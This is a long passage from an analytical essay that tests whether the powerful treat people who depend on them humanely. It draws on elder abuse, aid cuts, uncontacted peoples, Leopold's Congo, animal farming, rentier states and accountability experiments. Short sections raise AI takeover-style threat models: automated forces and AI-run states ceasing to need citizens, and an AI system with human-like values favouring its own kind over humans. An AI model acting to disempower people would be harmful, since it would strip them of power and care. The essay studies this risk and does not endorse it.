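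The desire for insurance can explain much of this spending, though, since anyone can have a stroke or a disabled child, and nearly everyone expects to grow old. The old also vote in large numbers, and disabled people have relatives who vote.

Nazi Germany shows what can happen without those voters. The regime used propaganda to tell the public how much it cost to care for disabled people, and between 1939 and 1945 doctors, nurses and officials killed about 250,000 of them. Hitler halted the gassings in August 1941, soon after a Catholic bishop denounced them in a sermon, but staff kept killing patients with drugs and starvation.

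Spending also can't show how carers behave in private. In *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (2018), Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues combined nine studies of abuse by staff in homes for older people and compared residents' reports with earlier estimates for older people living in the community.

| Abuse in the past year | Residents of institutions | Older people in the community |
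|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 33.4% | 11.6% |
| Physical | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| Financial | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Neglect | 11.6% | 4.2% |
| Sexual | 1.9% | 0.9% |

The figures for institutions are very uncertain, because each comes from only three or four small studies. The plausible range for physical abuse runs from 1.9% to 58.3%. Residents of institutions are also frailer than other old people, so living in an institution may not itself raise the risk. On the other hand, the studies mostly questioned residents with normal cognition. Residents with dementia often can't report abuse, and cognitive impairment makes abuse more likely.

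Staff's own reports were similar. About 64% admitted to some abuse in the past year, under a broad definition that included even a single act or omission that caused distress. About 9% admitted to physical abuse. If 20 staff look after a resident during a year, the chance that at least one has physically abused somebody is about 86%, though the victim may have been someone else. Yon and colleagues also note that staff often retaliate violently against aggressive residents. Being able to hit a carer doesn't protect a confused resident who can't make the carer regret hitting back.

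Younger disabled people face serious risks too. *Prevalence of Sexual Abuse in Adults with Intellectual Disability* (Tomsa, Gutu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 25 studies and estimated that about a third of these adults had been sexually abused in adulthood, whether or not they lived in an institution. Rich societies spend a lot to keep very dependent people alive, but many of the individuals who have power over them mistreat them.

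### Aid to people abroad

Voters in rich countries will almost never need foreign aid, so it is a better measure of sympathy than domestic welfare is. The OECD (2026) reports that the main donor countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined income, down from 0.34% the year before. Adjusted for inflation, aid fell by 23.1%, the largest drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%. Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income, and Norway gave the largest share, 1.03%.

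Some of this money served purposes other than helping poor people abroad. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) shows that donors spent 13% of it on refugees in their own countries. Including funds from European Union institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion, much of it in loans, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukrainians were in great need, but European donors also had a strong interest in stopping Russia.

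Donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7% in 2025. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) estimates that aid would have risen in 2026 if each donor had kept giving the same share of its income. Instead, it projects that health aid will be 29–46% lower in 2026 than in 2024, and that money for malaria control will fall by up to 60%. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from abroad and stands to lose half of its health aid from individual donor governments. Those donors are withdrawing humane treatment from Malawian patients, who have no vote in the donor countries and no claim that a court would hear.

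Private charity changes this only slightly. Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, roughly 2% of GDP, but only about 6% of it went to international causes. The American government credits its HIV programme, which began in 2003 and uses a small share of the country's income, with saving about 25 million lives. Seth Herd can fairly cite that as evidence for his view that slight goodwill can do a lot of good when backed by great wealth. But donor governments have given only about a quarter of the 1% that the ruler gave in the earlier calculation, and they cut their giving by almost a quarter in one year.

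### Peoples who avoid contact

Barnett thought that economically irrelevant people are rarely in anyone's way. Peoples who avoid all contact with outsiders are a good test of this claim, because they do not trade with outsiders or threaten anyone beyond their own land. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such groups, 124 of them in Brazil, and finds that logging, mining and other resource extraction threaten 96% of all the groups.

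The campaign group Survival International warns that almost half of the world's uncontacted Indigenous peoples could disappear within ten years. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), the secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples said he lacked the information to endorse that forecast, but he agreed that the world was at a tipping point. The threat to these peoples' land is harder to dispute, and it counts against Barnett's claim.

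India neither needs nor fears the Sentinelese or the Shompen, but it treats them very differently. It bars outsiders from North Sentinel Island, and when islanders killed an American missionary who landed there illegally in 2018, the government did not punish them. Yet it plans to build a huge port on Great Nicobar, the home of the mostly uncontacted Shompen, and Survival International warns that the project could destroy them. North Sentinel has little that outsiders want, while Great Nicobar lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

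Brazil and Peru also treat isolated groups differently. Until 1987 Brazilian officials sought out these groups, many of whose members then died of disease. The government now leaves them alone unless they seek contact. According to Down To Earth's *Largest population of isolated communities in the Amazon under imminent threat*, Brazil gives some form of protection to 90% of its part of a border forest where many isolated groups live. Logging concessions cover 500,000 hectares of Peru's part. In November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá people reportedly came to a Brazilian village and asked for food. According to *Rare images of isolated Indigenous group in Brazil highlight threats* (2026), the government's Indigenous agency then started a plan to limit health risks and repeated that it was not seeking contact.

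A few weeks earlier, a Peruvian commission had declined to enlarge a reserve for the Mashco Piro, one of the largest uncontacted peoples. AP's *Peru's move to reconsider protections for uncontacted Mashco Piro raises fears* reports that a government study recommended the larger reserve in 2016, and that logging concessions overlap the proposed extension. The commission chose to revisit the study. A policy expert in El Comercio's *Perú* sees a pattern of officials voting as a bloc against new reserves. So conscience has improved policy in Brazil, but the loggers are winning in neighbouring Peru, which faces much the same choice.

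Well-meaning outsiders have done great harm as well. Superinteressante's *Os últimos povos isolados* recounts how evangelical missionaries approached the Zo'é of northern Brazil with gifts in the 1980s, and how a quarter of the Zo'é then died of illnesses such as flu. (The mission disputes this account.)

### The United States and weaker states after 1990

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States could have defeated almost any small country, but it annexed none. The next two decades also had few wars between states. Admirers of this period credit liberal democratic values and argue that a fanatical government with the same advantage would have conquered its neighbours. On the EA Forum, Rozendal explained the restraint by arguing that trade was more profitable than occupation.

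Suppose seizing a small country would bring in 20 a year, occupying it would cost 25, and trading with it yields 5. Conquest loses 5 a year, so even a government without a conscience would choose to trade. Iraq roughly fits this pattern. The United States spent at least $800 billion on the war it began there in 2003, enough to buy a great deal of oil, and lost about 4,500 soldiers. Those who think moral values restrain strong countries can answer that American forces did not seize Iraq's oil. When Iraq auctioned oil contracts in 2009, Chinese, Russian and European companies won many of them.

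An older war suggests that democratic institutions were not enough to protect weaker peoples. The United States already had elections and a liberal constitution when it took the Philippines from Spain in 1898. It then fought Filipinos who wanted independence, and at least 200,000 civilians died, mostly from hunger and disease. By 1990 Americans thought worse of empire, but conquest had also become less profitable, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

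A dispute about cotton separates the effects of power from those of values more clearly. American subsidies lowered world cotton prices, which hurt growers in Brazil and in four poor African countries, Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali. Brazil won a case at the World Trade Organization and gained the right to retaliate against American goods and patents. The United States then paid Brazil's cotton industry so that Brazil would not retaliate, with a final payment of $300 million in 2014. The African countries had complained about the same subsidies, but their trade was too small for a threat to matter. They received some development aid for their cotton farmers but no comparable settlement, as the equality view predicts.

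The strong have also sometimes failed to help people who had nothing to offer them. In 1994 Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people in a hundred days. The American government had no important interests there, and it supported withdrawing most of the United Nations peacekeepers.

The restraint may not last either. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to gain control of Greenland and the Panama Canal. A year later American troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas, and Trump said that American oil companies would move in. Trade explains more of the record than values do, though values probably made conquest less attractive too. In the example above, if machines cut the cost of occupation from 25 to 5, conquest would bring in 15 a year, three times as much as trade, and restraint would depend much more on values.

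### Animals

Animals give each side of the argument some of its best evidence, since no animal can organize a revolt or sue.

The treatment of pets is a hopeful example. Americans spent about $150 billion on pets in 2024, nearly as much as all the main donor countries gave in foreign aid in 2025. Few pets do any work, yet owners pay for their surgery and grieve for them when they die. This is hard to explain if people value only those who can help or hurt them.

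But a pet receives humane treatment, not fair treatment. An owner can legally have a healthy dog put down, and American shelters kill around 600,000 cats and dogs a year. Affection can also cause suffering. Breeders have given French bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe, and buyers like the faces so much that the breed has become the most popular in the United States. cousin_it worried that a ruler might create new creatures and like them better than people, but dog breeding suggests that those creatures might not fare well either.

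Wild species have gained protection mainly when protecting them meant giving up little. Commercial whalers killed almost 3 million whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the countries that regulate whaling voted to suspend commercial hunting, and most have complied. By then petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil, and whalers had already killed most of the largest whales. This supports Herd's claim that modest goodwill is enough when the gain from taking is small.

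Farmed animals are the worst case. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, mostly chickens, and livestock now outweigh all wild mammals by more than ten to one. One commenter on Zack's post argued that modern people look down on those who once burned cats for fun, yet do similar things on a vastly larger scale for slightly tastier food. Hardly any of this involves a wish to be cruel, and most people who benefit, like the owners of Caribbean annuities, never see what happens.

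The law makes the same distinction between animals. An American who kept a dog for months in a crate too narrow for it to turn around would risk prosecution, but many farmers keep pregnant pigs that way. Most states exempt customary farming practices from their cruelty laws. Federal law requires slaughterhouses to make cattle and pigs unconscious before killing them, but regulators don't apply it to poultry, which make up about 98% of the land animals killed. Pigs are roughly as intelligent as dogs, so the difference in treatment must come mostly from what people want from each.

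Being needed protects a weaker party only if that party can refuse to cooperate. Strictly speaking, people do need farmed animals, but they don't need the animals' cooperation. A hen, for example, can't withhold her eggs to get a larger cage.

Egg buying also shows how people behave when generosity costs little. A large American study in 2015 found that eggs from cage-free barns cost about 36% more to produce, or roughly 2 cents an egg. For someone who eats 280 eggs a year, that is $5.60. In 2008 about 95% of American hens lived in cages, so nearly all shoppers were buying caged eggs. That year, 63% of California's voters backed a law to give hens more room. Many people must have voted for the law while still buying eggs from hens in small cages.

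They were not necessarily hypocrites, because one shopper's choice makes almost no difference to hens, while a law binds every producer and spares voters from having to think about the issue each week. This suggests that we can rely on ordinary morality to produce better laws, but not to produce better behaviour without them.

Wealth has not made people kinder to farmed animals either. World meat production per person has roughly doubled since the early 1960s, as rising incomes let more people buy meat. Eating meat may also weaken people's concern for animals. In 2010 the psychologists Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave 108 people either dried beef or nuts, and those who ate the beef then expressed less moral concern for animals. The study was small, but its result fits the way slaveholders changed their justifications when the old ones stopped working. If companies learn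 to make meat cheaply without animals, most people may come to condemn the treatment of farm animals soon after they stop profiting from it, as happened with whaling.

Farming is a poor guide to how a human dictator would treat subjects, because most people think that species matters a great deal. Someone who eats pigs would be horrified at the thought of eating a helpless person. Farming is more worrying as a guide to how an AI system with human-like values would treat humans, since the system might copy either people's special concern for human beings or their habit of favouring their own kind.

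Language also makes a difference. Former slaves won allies in Britain by petitioning Parliament and writing books about their lives, which pigs can't do. But speech helps only when someone with power listens, and the Cherokees lost their land even though they had their own newspaper.

The comparison with farmed animals is weakest on profit, because farmers breed chickens for people to eat, and a ruler served by capable machines would have no similar use for human bodies. Such a ruler might treat people more like wild animals on land that could grow crops. Companies that clear forests for palm oil destroy the habitat of orangutans, usually without any hostility toward them.

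### States that do not need their citizens

Even people who work, pay taxes and serve in armies may not always have the protection of being needed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to give them a say. They think this dependence may give citizens more control over the state than elections do, though elections are more visible.

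Suppose that schools and courts cost a government 30 a year, and that citizens pay 100 in tax with them but only 60 without. Closing them would save 30 but lose 40 in tax, so even a selfish ruler keeps them open. Now suppose that AI companies pay 990 in tax, and that citizens, who have mostly lost their jobs, pay only 10 with schools and courts and 6 without. Closing them would still save 30 but lose only 4, so a selfish ruler would gain by closing them.

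Kulveit and colleagues cite the rentier state as a warning. A rentier state funds itself with income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. These states have a mixed record.

| Country | Situation when large oil revenues began | Who has shared in them |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Established democracy | Nearly everyone, through public services and a fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Kuwait and Qatar | Ruling families, few citizens | Citizens, but not most of the foreign workers who outnumber them |
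| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship | Mainly the president's family and its allies |

Oil gave Equatorial Guinea one of Africa's highest average incomes, but most of its people stayed poor. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, goes too far in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman also live in abject poverty, since both governments provide free schooling and health care. But rulers may share wealth to keep power as well as from goodwill. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new benefits.

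Statistical studies also disagree. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found little sign that oil itself had made them more autocratic. One way to reconcile these findings is that oil helps existing rulers and institutions survive, whether they are good, as in Norway, or bad, as in Equatorial Guinea.

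Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make rulers even less dependent on their people than oil does. An oil state still needs people to staff its police and army, and those people can refuse orders or join a revolt. Automated forces would do neither, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began. The Saudi king's motive for generosity in 2011 would then largely disappear. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complex that ordinary people could not use them. All this could happen without anyone planning it, because governments and companies that insist on keeping people in these roles would fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to replace them.

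People might stay rich while losing power. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which citizens live comfortably and still vote but have little influence over what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they could struggle to afford even food and energy because AI systems would outbid them for land and other scarce resources. Relative disempowerment could be humane, but people would keep their comforts only as long as those in power allowed it.

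Critics reply that people would still own the AI companies and elect the politicians, and could change course once the harm became obvious. Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues point to climate change, where governments have known about the danger for decades and still do too little. Zack argues, more harshly, that elections once gave a rough idea of who would win a civil war, and that where people have no military value, their votes count only if whoever holds power cares about them. Military value can't be the whole explanation for voting rights, because democracies gave women the vote without expecting them to fight and let people keep it into their nineties.

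The abundance that removes the state's need for citizens would also make them cheap to support. In the made-up budget, schools and courts take 30 out of 1,000 in revenue, so a government with a little goodwill could easily afford them. But if it gave citizens the same share of its revenue as donor countries give of their income in aid, it would spend only 2.6, or 10.3 at Norway's rate. To do better, rulers would have to care more about their own citizens than rich countries care about foreigners. They probably would at first, since they would share a language, a history and often relatives with them. That concern is much less certain to last for generations if rulers don't depend on their citizens.

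*Position* recommends passing the AI tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. Norway's experience gives this some support, because democratic institutions were already in place when the oil money arrived. But Norwegian governments have always needed Norwegians, who run the oil platforms, serve in the army and can go on strike.

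## When accountability restrains abuse and when it drives it

Leopold II ruled two countries at once but was accountable to people in only one of them. When he was king of Belgium, from 1865 to 1909, the constitution required him to share power with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a territory more than 70 times the size of Belgium, where he held sole power.

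*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) treats this as a natural experiment. Leopold ruled both countries, so his character can't explain why he treated them differently. Bueno de Mesquita prefers an explanation from a theory he developed with three colleagues. Every ruler needs the support of some group, called the winning coalition, to stay in power. Rulers can keep this group loyal with personal favours, or with things that benefit everyone, such as roads and security.

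Suppose a ruler has 1 million francs and could spend it on public works worth 10 francs to each inhabitant. If the ruler relies on 100 officers, he does better to pay them 10,000 francs each. If he relies on 200,000 supporters, he could pay them only 5 francs each, so public works would please them more. The two options are worth the same to supporters when there are 100,000 of them, whether the ruler is kind or cruel.

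In Belgium, Leopold backed a large programme of road and railway building in 1886. In 1889 he supported a law that barred children under twelve from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day. In the Congo he demanded rubber, and an army called the Force Publique extracted it through beatings, mutilation and murder. Bueno de Mesquita cites estimates of up to ten million deaths. That figure is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

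The Congolese could not remove Leopold. His rule began to weaken when Edmund Morel, who worked for a British shipping company, noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory to Belgium and carried back little except weapons. He concluded that nobody was paying the workers. Missionaries supplied eyewitness accounts, a British consul confirmed them, and in 1908 the Belgian parliament took over the colony. Parliament had some hold over Leopold because it had lent him money for the Congo in return for a right to annex it. Even so, it agreed to pay him 50 million francs. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Leopold gave up the Congo only after his supporters learned that he was dying and would soon be unable to reward them, so outrage may not have been the only cause.

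This is only one case, and the Belgian half of it doesn't fit the theory neatly. When Leopold came to the throne, 137,000 people out of nearly six million could vote, and most working men still had no vote in 1889. The law on child labour therefore helped families who couldn't punish anyone at an election. But workers had rioted in 1886, which may have frightened the government into reform.

Racism is another possible explanation for the difference. Bueno de Mesquita answers it by comparing Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory for 32 years after independence. Mobutu was Congolese, depended on a similarly small group of supporters, and also stole on a huge scale while his subjects stayed poor. This shows that a ruler doesn't need to be a racist to plunder the Congo. But Bueno de Mesquita holds Mobutu responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions,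 so racism, or the price of rubber, could well have made Leopold's rule worse.

The neighbouring French Congo is a harder case for the theory. France was a republic with millions of voters, yet it let private companies force Africans to gather rubber by methods similar to those used in Leopold's Congo. The historian Adam Hochschild reports estimates that the French Congo's rubber districts lost about half their population, roughly the same proportion as in Leopold's territory. Railways in France benefited French people who couldn't vote as well as those who could, but did nothing for people in Africa.

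### Tickets, audits and elections

Other researchers have studied many power-holders at once, when the chance of a penalty changed while the temptation stayed much the same. Diplomats at the United Nations in New York have immunity from prosecution, so until late 2002 they could safely ignore parking tickets. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, report that diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid in about five years. The most common offence was parking in a loading zone, typically across a driveway or the entrance to a business.

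Conscience restrained some diplomats very well. Those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan left almost no parking tickets unpaid, while the average Kuwaiti diplomat left about 249 a year. Fisman and Miguel compared 149 countries and found that diplomats from those that experts considered more corrupt had more violations, even after allowing for the countries' income.

Then the city began removing the diplomatic number plates from cars with several unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by 98%, from about 196 a year for the average country to fewer than 4. A count that included paid tickets also fell by more than 90%, so diplomats were getting fewer tickets, not just paying more of them.

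While diplomats had impunity, they broke the rules more the longer they stayed, so their conscience seems to have eroded, though slowly. Fisman and Miguel put the increase at 8.4% a month, but their regression measures time on a logarithmic scale, so the result means that violations rose by about 6% each time the length of a stay doubled. At that rate, a diplomat would commit about 41% more violations in the sixtieth month than in the first. For a diplomat from a country as honest as Norway, the increase would be about 87%, though from a very low starting rate.

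*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants of roughly $8,800. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken told officials in randomly chosen villages that auditors would definitely come. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated what each road had cost. In the ordinary villages, 27.7% of the reported spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in the villages that expected an audit. Other calculations put the reduction at 5 to 9 percentage points.

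The officials made up for some of this in other ways. Relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, possibly because the auditors didn't check who got the jobs.

So much money still went missing partly because audits seldom led to punishment. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was usually a missing receipt or an improper tender, which didn't prove theft. Losing an election may have worried officials more than prosecution. Olken estimated that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% where the village head would face voters within two years.

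Olken also tried getting more villagers to watch the officials. Invitations raised attendance at public spending meetings by about 40%. Missing wages fell, since workers knew what they had earned, but missing materials did not. Anonymous comment forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out. When the village government distributed them, its members could give them to their own supporters.

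Elections also matter in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row and have much less to fear from voters in the second. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal audits of 476 municipalities that the government had picked by lottery. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less of the federal money they received than second-term mayors did. Some of this theft harmed poor families. The town of Itapetinga advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother managed to bid.

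The gap between first- and second-term mayors remained when Ferraz and Finan compared mayors with equal political experience, though they can't entirely rule out that second-term mayors steal more because they have had longer to learn how or to be corrupted by power. They found little difference between the two groups in towns with local media or a public prosecutor. One likely reason is that reporters and prosecutors can still hurt a mayor who will never face another election. The prospect of re-election made the most difference in towns without local media, where voters could presumably still see that a clinic had no medicine. It had no such effect on less visible kinds of mismanagement.

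Voters did use the information when they had it. Ferraz and Finan (2006, *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*) compared towns that the government audited before an election with towns that it audited afterwards, and found that publishing the results significantly affected whether corrupt mayors won reelection.

Better records of police conduct may change little on their own. Police in Washington, DC, gave body cameras to 1,189 randomly chosen officers and left another 1,035 without them. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock followed the officers for at least seven months in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Per 1,000 officers, those with cameras used force about 74 more times a year and drew 57 more complaints than those without, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

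Yokum and colleagues suggest that officers may forget about the camera, that bystanders' phones may already have been restraining them, or that Washington may differ from other cities. Its police had already reformed their rules on force under a 2001 agreement with the Justice Department. I think another reason is that footage restrains an officer only if somebody watches it, objects and can impose a penalty, and the trial changed none of that. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a review of 30 studies, found that officers with cameras drew about 17% fewer complaints, while the effects on force varied widely. Fewer complaints could mean that the officers behaved better, or that people were less willing to complain.

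### Bands that control their leaders

In all these field studies, a state much stronger than the official did the checking. Nomadic foragers have no state, but many of their bands have no boss either. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argues that this is deliberate. In his account, most people would like to dominate others but want even more to avoid being dominated. The whole band therefore acts as a political coalition, watching for people who might victimize others and uniting against anyone who tries to dominate. A hunter who boasts or gives orders first meets gossip and ridicule. If he persists, the others ignore him, move away, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him.

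Suppose a bully has a strength of 3 and each of the other ten men in the band has a strength of 1. The bully can beat any one of them, but not four together. Each man is weak on his own but safe because he has allies, so the example fits both the equality view and the accountability view. Such a coalition needs members who know about the abuse, have a reason to oppose it, and are able to stop the bully. In a small camp, everyone soon hears what he did. Anyone could be his next victim, so even those he has left alone have a reason to care. The men can also stop him with poisoned arrows, which kill strong men as easily as weak ones.

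These conditions mainly protect members of the coalition. In many of the societies Boehm studied, equality held mainly among adult men. His evidence also comes from anthropologists' reports, which vary in quality, and few of the anthropologists had seen anyone kill a bully.

This can work even if foragers don't love equality. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) argue that people in these societies mostly protect their own status, food and independence, and that relative equality is the result. An experiment among the Hadza of Tanzania, reported in *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026), gives this some support. Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues privately asked 117 adults to redistribute food between themselves and an unnamed campmate. They could give or take, and they knew their choices would be anonymous. Many accepted inequality as long as it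 favoured them. Hadza generosity in daily life therefore seems to depend partly on campmates who can see the food and demand some of it.

### Answering to somebody else

Leopold escaped accountability in the Congo, but his soldiers answered to superiors who set quotas for rubber, paid commissions to those who met them and wanted severed hands as proof that the soldiers had killed rebels. Bueno de Mesquita quotes a soldier who told a missionary that men who failed to bring rubber were killed, and that the commissioner had promised a shorter term of service in return for plenty of hands. This accountability made the soldiers more brutal, because the superiors who checked their work and punished failure wanted rubber.

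Something similar happened in Colombia under an elected government. In the 2000s the army rewarded units for killing guerrillas. Soldiers responded by luring away poor young men, killing them and dressing the bodies as guerrillas. A Colombian tribunal has counted at least 6,402 such victims between 2002 and 2008. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found more of these murders where colonels, who had stronger reasons than generals to seek promotion, commanded a larger share of the brigades. They also found more where local courts were weak, so soldiers who were under too much pressure from their commanders also faced too little scrutiny from judges.

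Shareholders can have the same effect from thousands of miles away. The East India Company, a British trading firm, won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. Its shareholders soon voted to raise their dividend from 6% to 10%, and Bengalis had no vote at their meetings. A famine in 1769–70 then killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps a third by contemporary estimates. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that the Company had used force to collect more tax in 1771 than it had in 1768.

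The Company's record was not simply a matter of obedience, though. Many of its officials made fortunes from bribes and private trade, against the wishes of the directors in London, who wanted that money for the Company. Stricter control by shareholders might have reduced this private theft while keeping the taxes just as high. (Parliament later impeached Hastings for his conduct in India, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795.)

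Elected governments can be worse for outsiders than distant, unelected ones. In 1838 stockmen murdered about 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek in New South Wales. The London-appointed governor insisted on a prosecution, and seven of the killers were hanged despite furious protests from settlers. Queensland got its own parliament in 1859. Over the following decades its government paid for a mounted force, the Native Police, that killed thousands of Aboriginal people as settlers moved onto their land. When Western Australia became self-governing in 1890, Britain kept control of Aboriginal affairs because it feared what the colonists would do. The colonists resented this and got control in 1897.

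London's governors had presided over most of the early dispossession, and Myall Creek is famous partly because such prosecutions were so rare. But a governor who answered to London could hang settlers without the political risk that would have stopped a politician who needed their votes.

The American South allows a cleaner comparison, because the same states held elections before and after they excluded Black voters. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,300 in 1900, after it adopted a new constitution. White politicians then risked few votes by taking money from Black schools. In Alabama, public spending per Black pupil was roughly equal to spending per white pupil in 1890, but by 1910 it was less than a third as much. Other things changed in those years too, so the economist Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on either side of state borders. He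 found that poll taxes and literacy tests cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, and had no significant effect on white schools.

The effect also worked in reverse. Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found that after the Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests, states that had used them increased funding more for counties with larger Black populations, compared with states that had never used them. White Southerners' consciences may also have improved during the 1960s, but that would not explain why the change was larger where Black people had gained the vote.

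In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann built a general theory from cases of mass killing. He argued that democracy, or rule by the people, becomes dangerous when "the people" comes to mean one ethnic group. Other groups on the same land then look like obstacles to self-government. He considered the danger greatest in countries that are just becoming democratic and in settler colonies, where he found that settlers generally killed more native people when they controlled their own government. He did not think established democracies often murder their own citizens.

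The political scientist David Laitin objected that Mann had not shown that democracy makes mass killing more likely. Dictatorships or wartime regimes were responsible for many of the worst cases in the book, including the Holocaust. Barbara Harff did a statistical study of 126 civil wars and political collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. She found that the risk was about three and a half times as high under autocracies as under democracies.

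Settler colonies also differed in their need for Indigenous labor, not only in their constitutions. Settlers who wanted land had little use for the people living on it, while Spanish landowners in Mexico and Peru needed Indigenous workers. Some of what Mann attributed to self-government may therefore come from this difference. Laitin has the stronger case about democracies in general, but Mann's narrower point still holds, because elections don't protect people who have no vote from a majority that wants what they own.

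### When the person giving orders is watching

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested whether ordinary people would hurt a stranger if an authority told them to. Participants at Yale believed they were helping with a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to raise the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other man was an actor who received no shocks. Milgram then varied the situation.

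| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, ordering each increase | 65% |
| Participant does other tasks while someone else gives the shocks | 93% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |

In the fourth row, participants could choose any voltage, with no penalty for cruelty, and 38 out of 40 never went beyond 150 volts, the point at which the victim first demanded to be let go. Conscience restrained them quite well when nobody was pressing them to hurt him. Most of the cruelty in the first row came from answering to the experimenter.

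In Milgram's obedience experiments, some participants who took orders by telephone gave weaker shocks than the experimenter wanted and told him they were following his instructions. Less supervision let them be merciful. By contrast, in experiments on generosity, being seen tended to make powerful people kinder, presumably because the audience approved of kindness.

Critics have found serious problems with Milgram's work. The psychologist Gina Perry studied the recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from his script to keep people going, and that many participants doubted the shocks were real. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants cooperated because they believed in the scientific project, and that direct orders worked badly. The experimenter also had no real penalty to impose, since participants could keep their pay whatever they did, so by the definition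 used here they were under pressure but not fully accountable. If disapproval alone could produce this much obedience, a superior who can sack or shoot people can presumably produce more.

### Judged on method or on results

The effect of accountability depends on what the audience asks about as well as who the audience is. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1999 and found that having to justify a decision improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People need to know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know what answer the audience wants. If they know which answer it wants, they mostly give it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain, they tend to spend their effort defending the decision.

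Lerner and Tetlock also distinguished accountability for outcomes from accountability for process. A manager who answers for outcomes has to show good results, while one who answers for process has to show that they decided carefully. They found that process accountability generally led to more balanced judgements. People who answer for outcomes often keep putting money into a failing project, because stopping would mean admitting a bad result.

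Most of this research measured accuracy and effort, so it doesn't directly show how people treat someone weaker. Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau came closer in 2013 by studying moral hazard, where one person takes a risk and others bear the loss. They found that people with more power made more self-serving decisions with other people's money. Holding them accountable for how they decided, but not for the results, reduced this effect.

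A gamble shows why results may be a poor test. Suppose a fund manager can make a bet with clients' money that has a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200. On average the clients lose 11, but nine times out of ten the result looks good and the manager collects a bonus. Someone who judged the method would see the problem before the loss.

Process accountability can also fail, because people can follow the procedure and still do harm. Olken's auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, and someone careful could have stolen money while keeping perfect receipts. A procedure can also be unjust in itself. Even if Louisiana's registrars had applied the literacy test exactly as the law required, it would still have excluded many people whose schools the state had severely underfunded. The most useful procedure for the weaker party requires the decision-maker to hear that party's side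 and give reasons that someone else can check.

### What protection requires

In the model of the band and the farmers, the chance of a penalty, p, is really made up of three separate chances. Someone has to find out about the harm (v), whoever can punish it has to object (j), and the penalty has to reach the power-holder (r). So

p = v × j × r

If v, j and r are each 0.9, p is about 0.73. If any one of them falls to 0.05 while the other two stay at 0.9, p falls to about 0.04. Number plates raised r for diplomats whose violations the city had already recorded. Morel raised v in a country where enough people were ready to object once they knew. Cameras also raise v, but if j is 0.1 and r is 0.9, doubling v from 0.5 to 1 raises p only from 0.045 to 0.09.

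This formula assumes that a judge who doesn't object does nothing. The Force Publique's officers did worse than nothing, because they rewarded the abuse. Let F be the penalty from someone who objects and R the reward from someone who approves. The expected effect on the power-holder is then

v × r × (jF − (1 − j)R)

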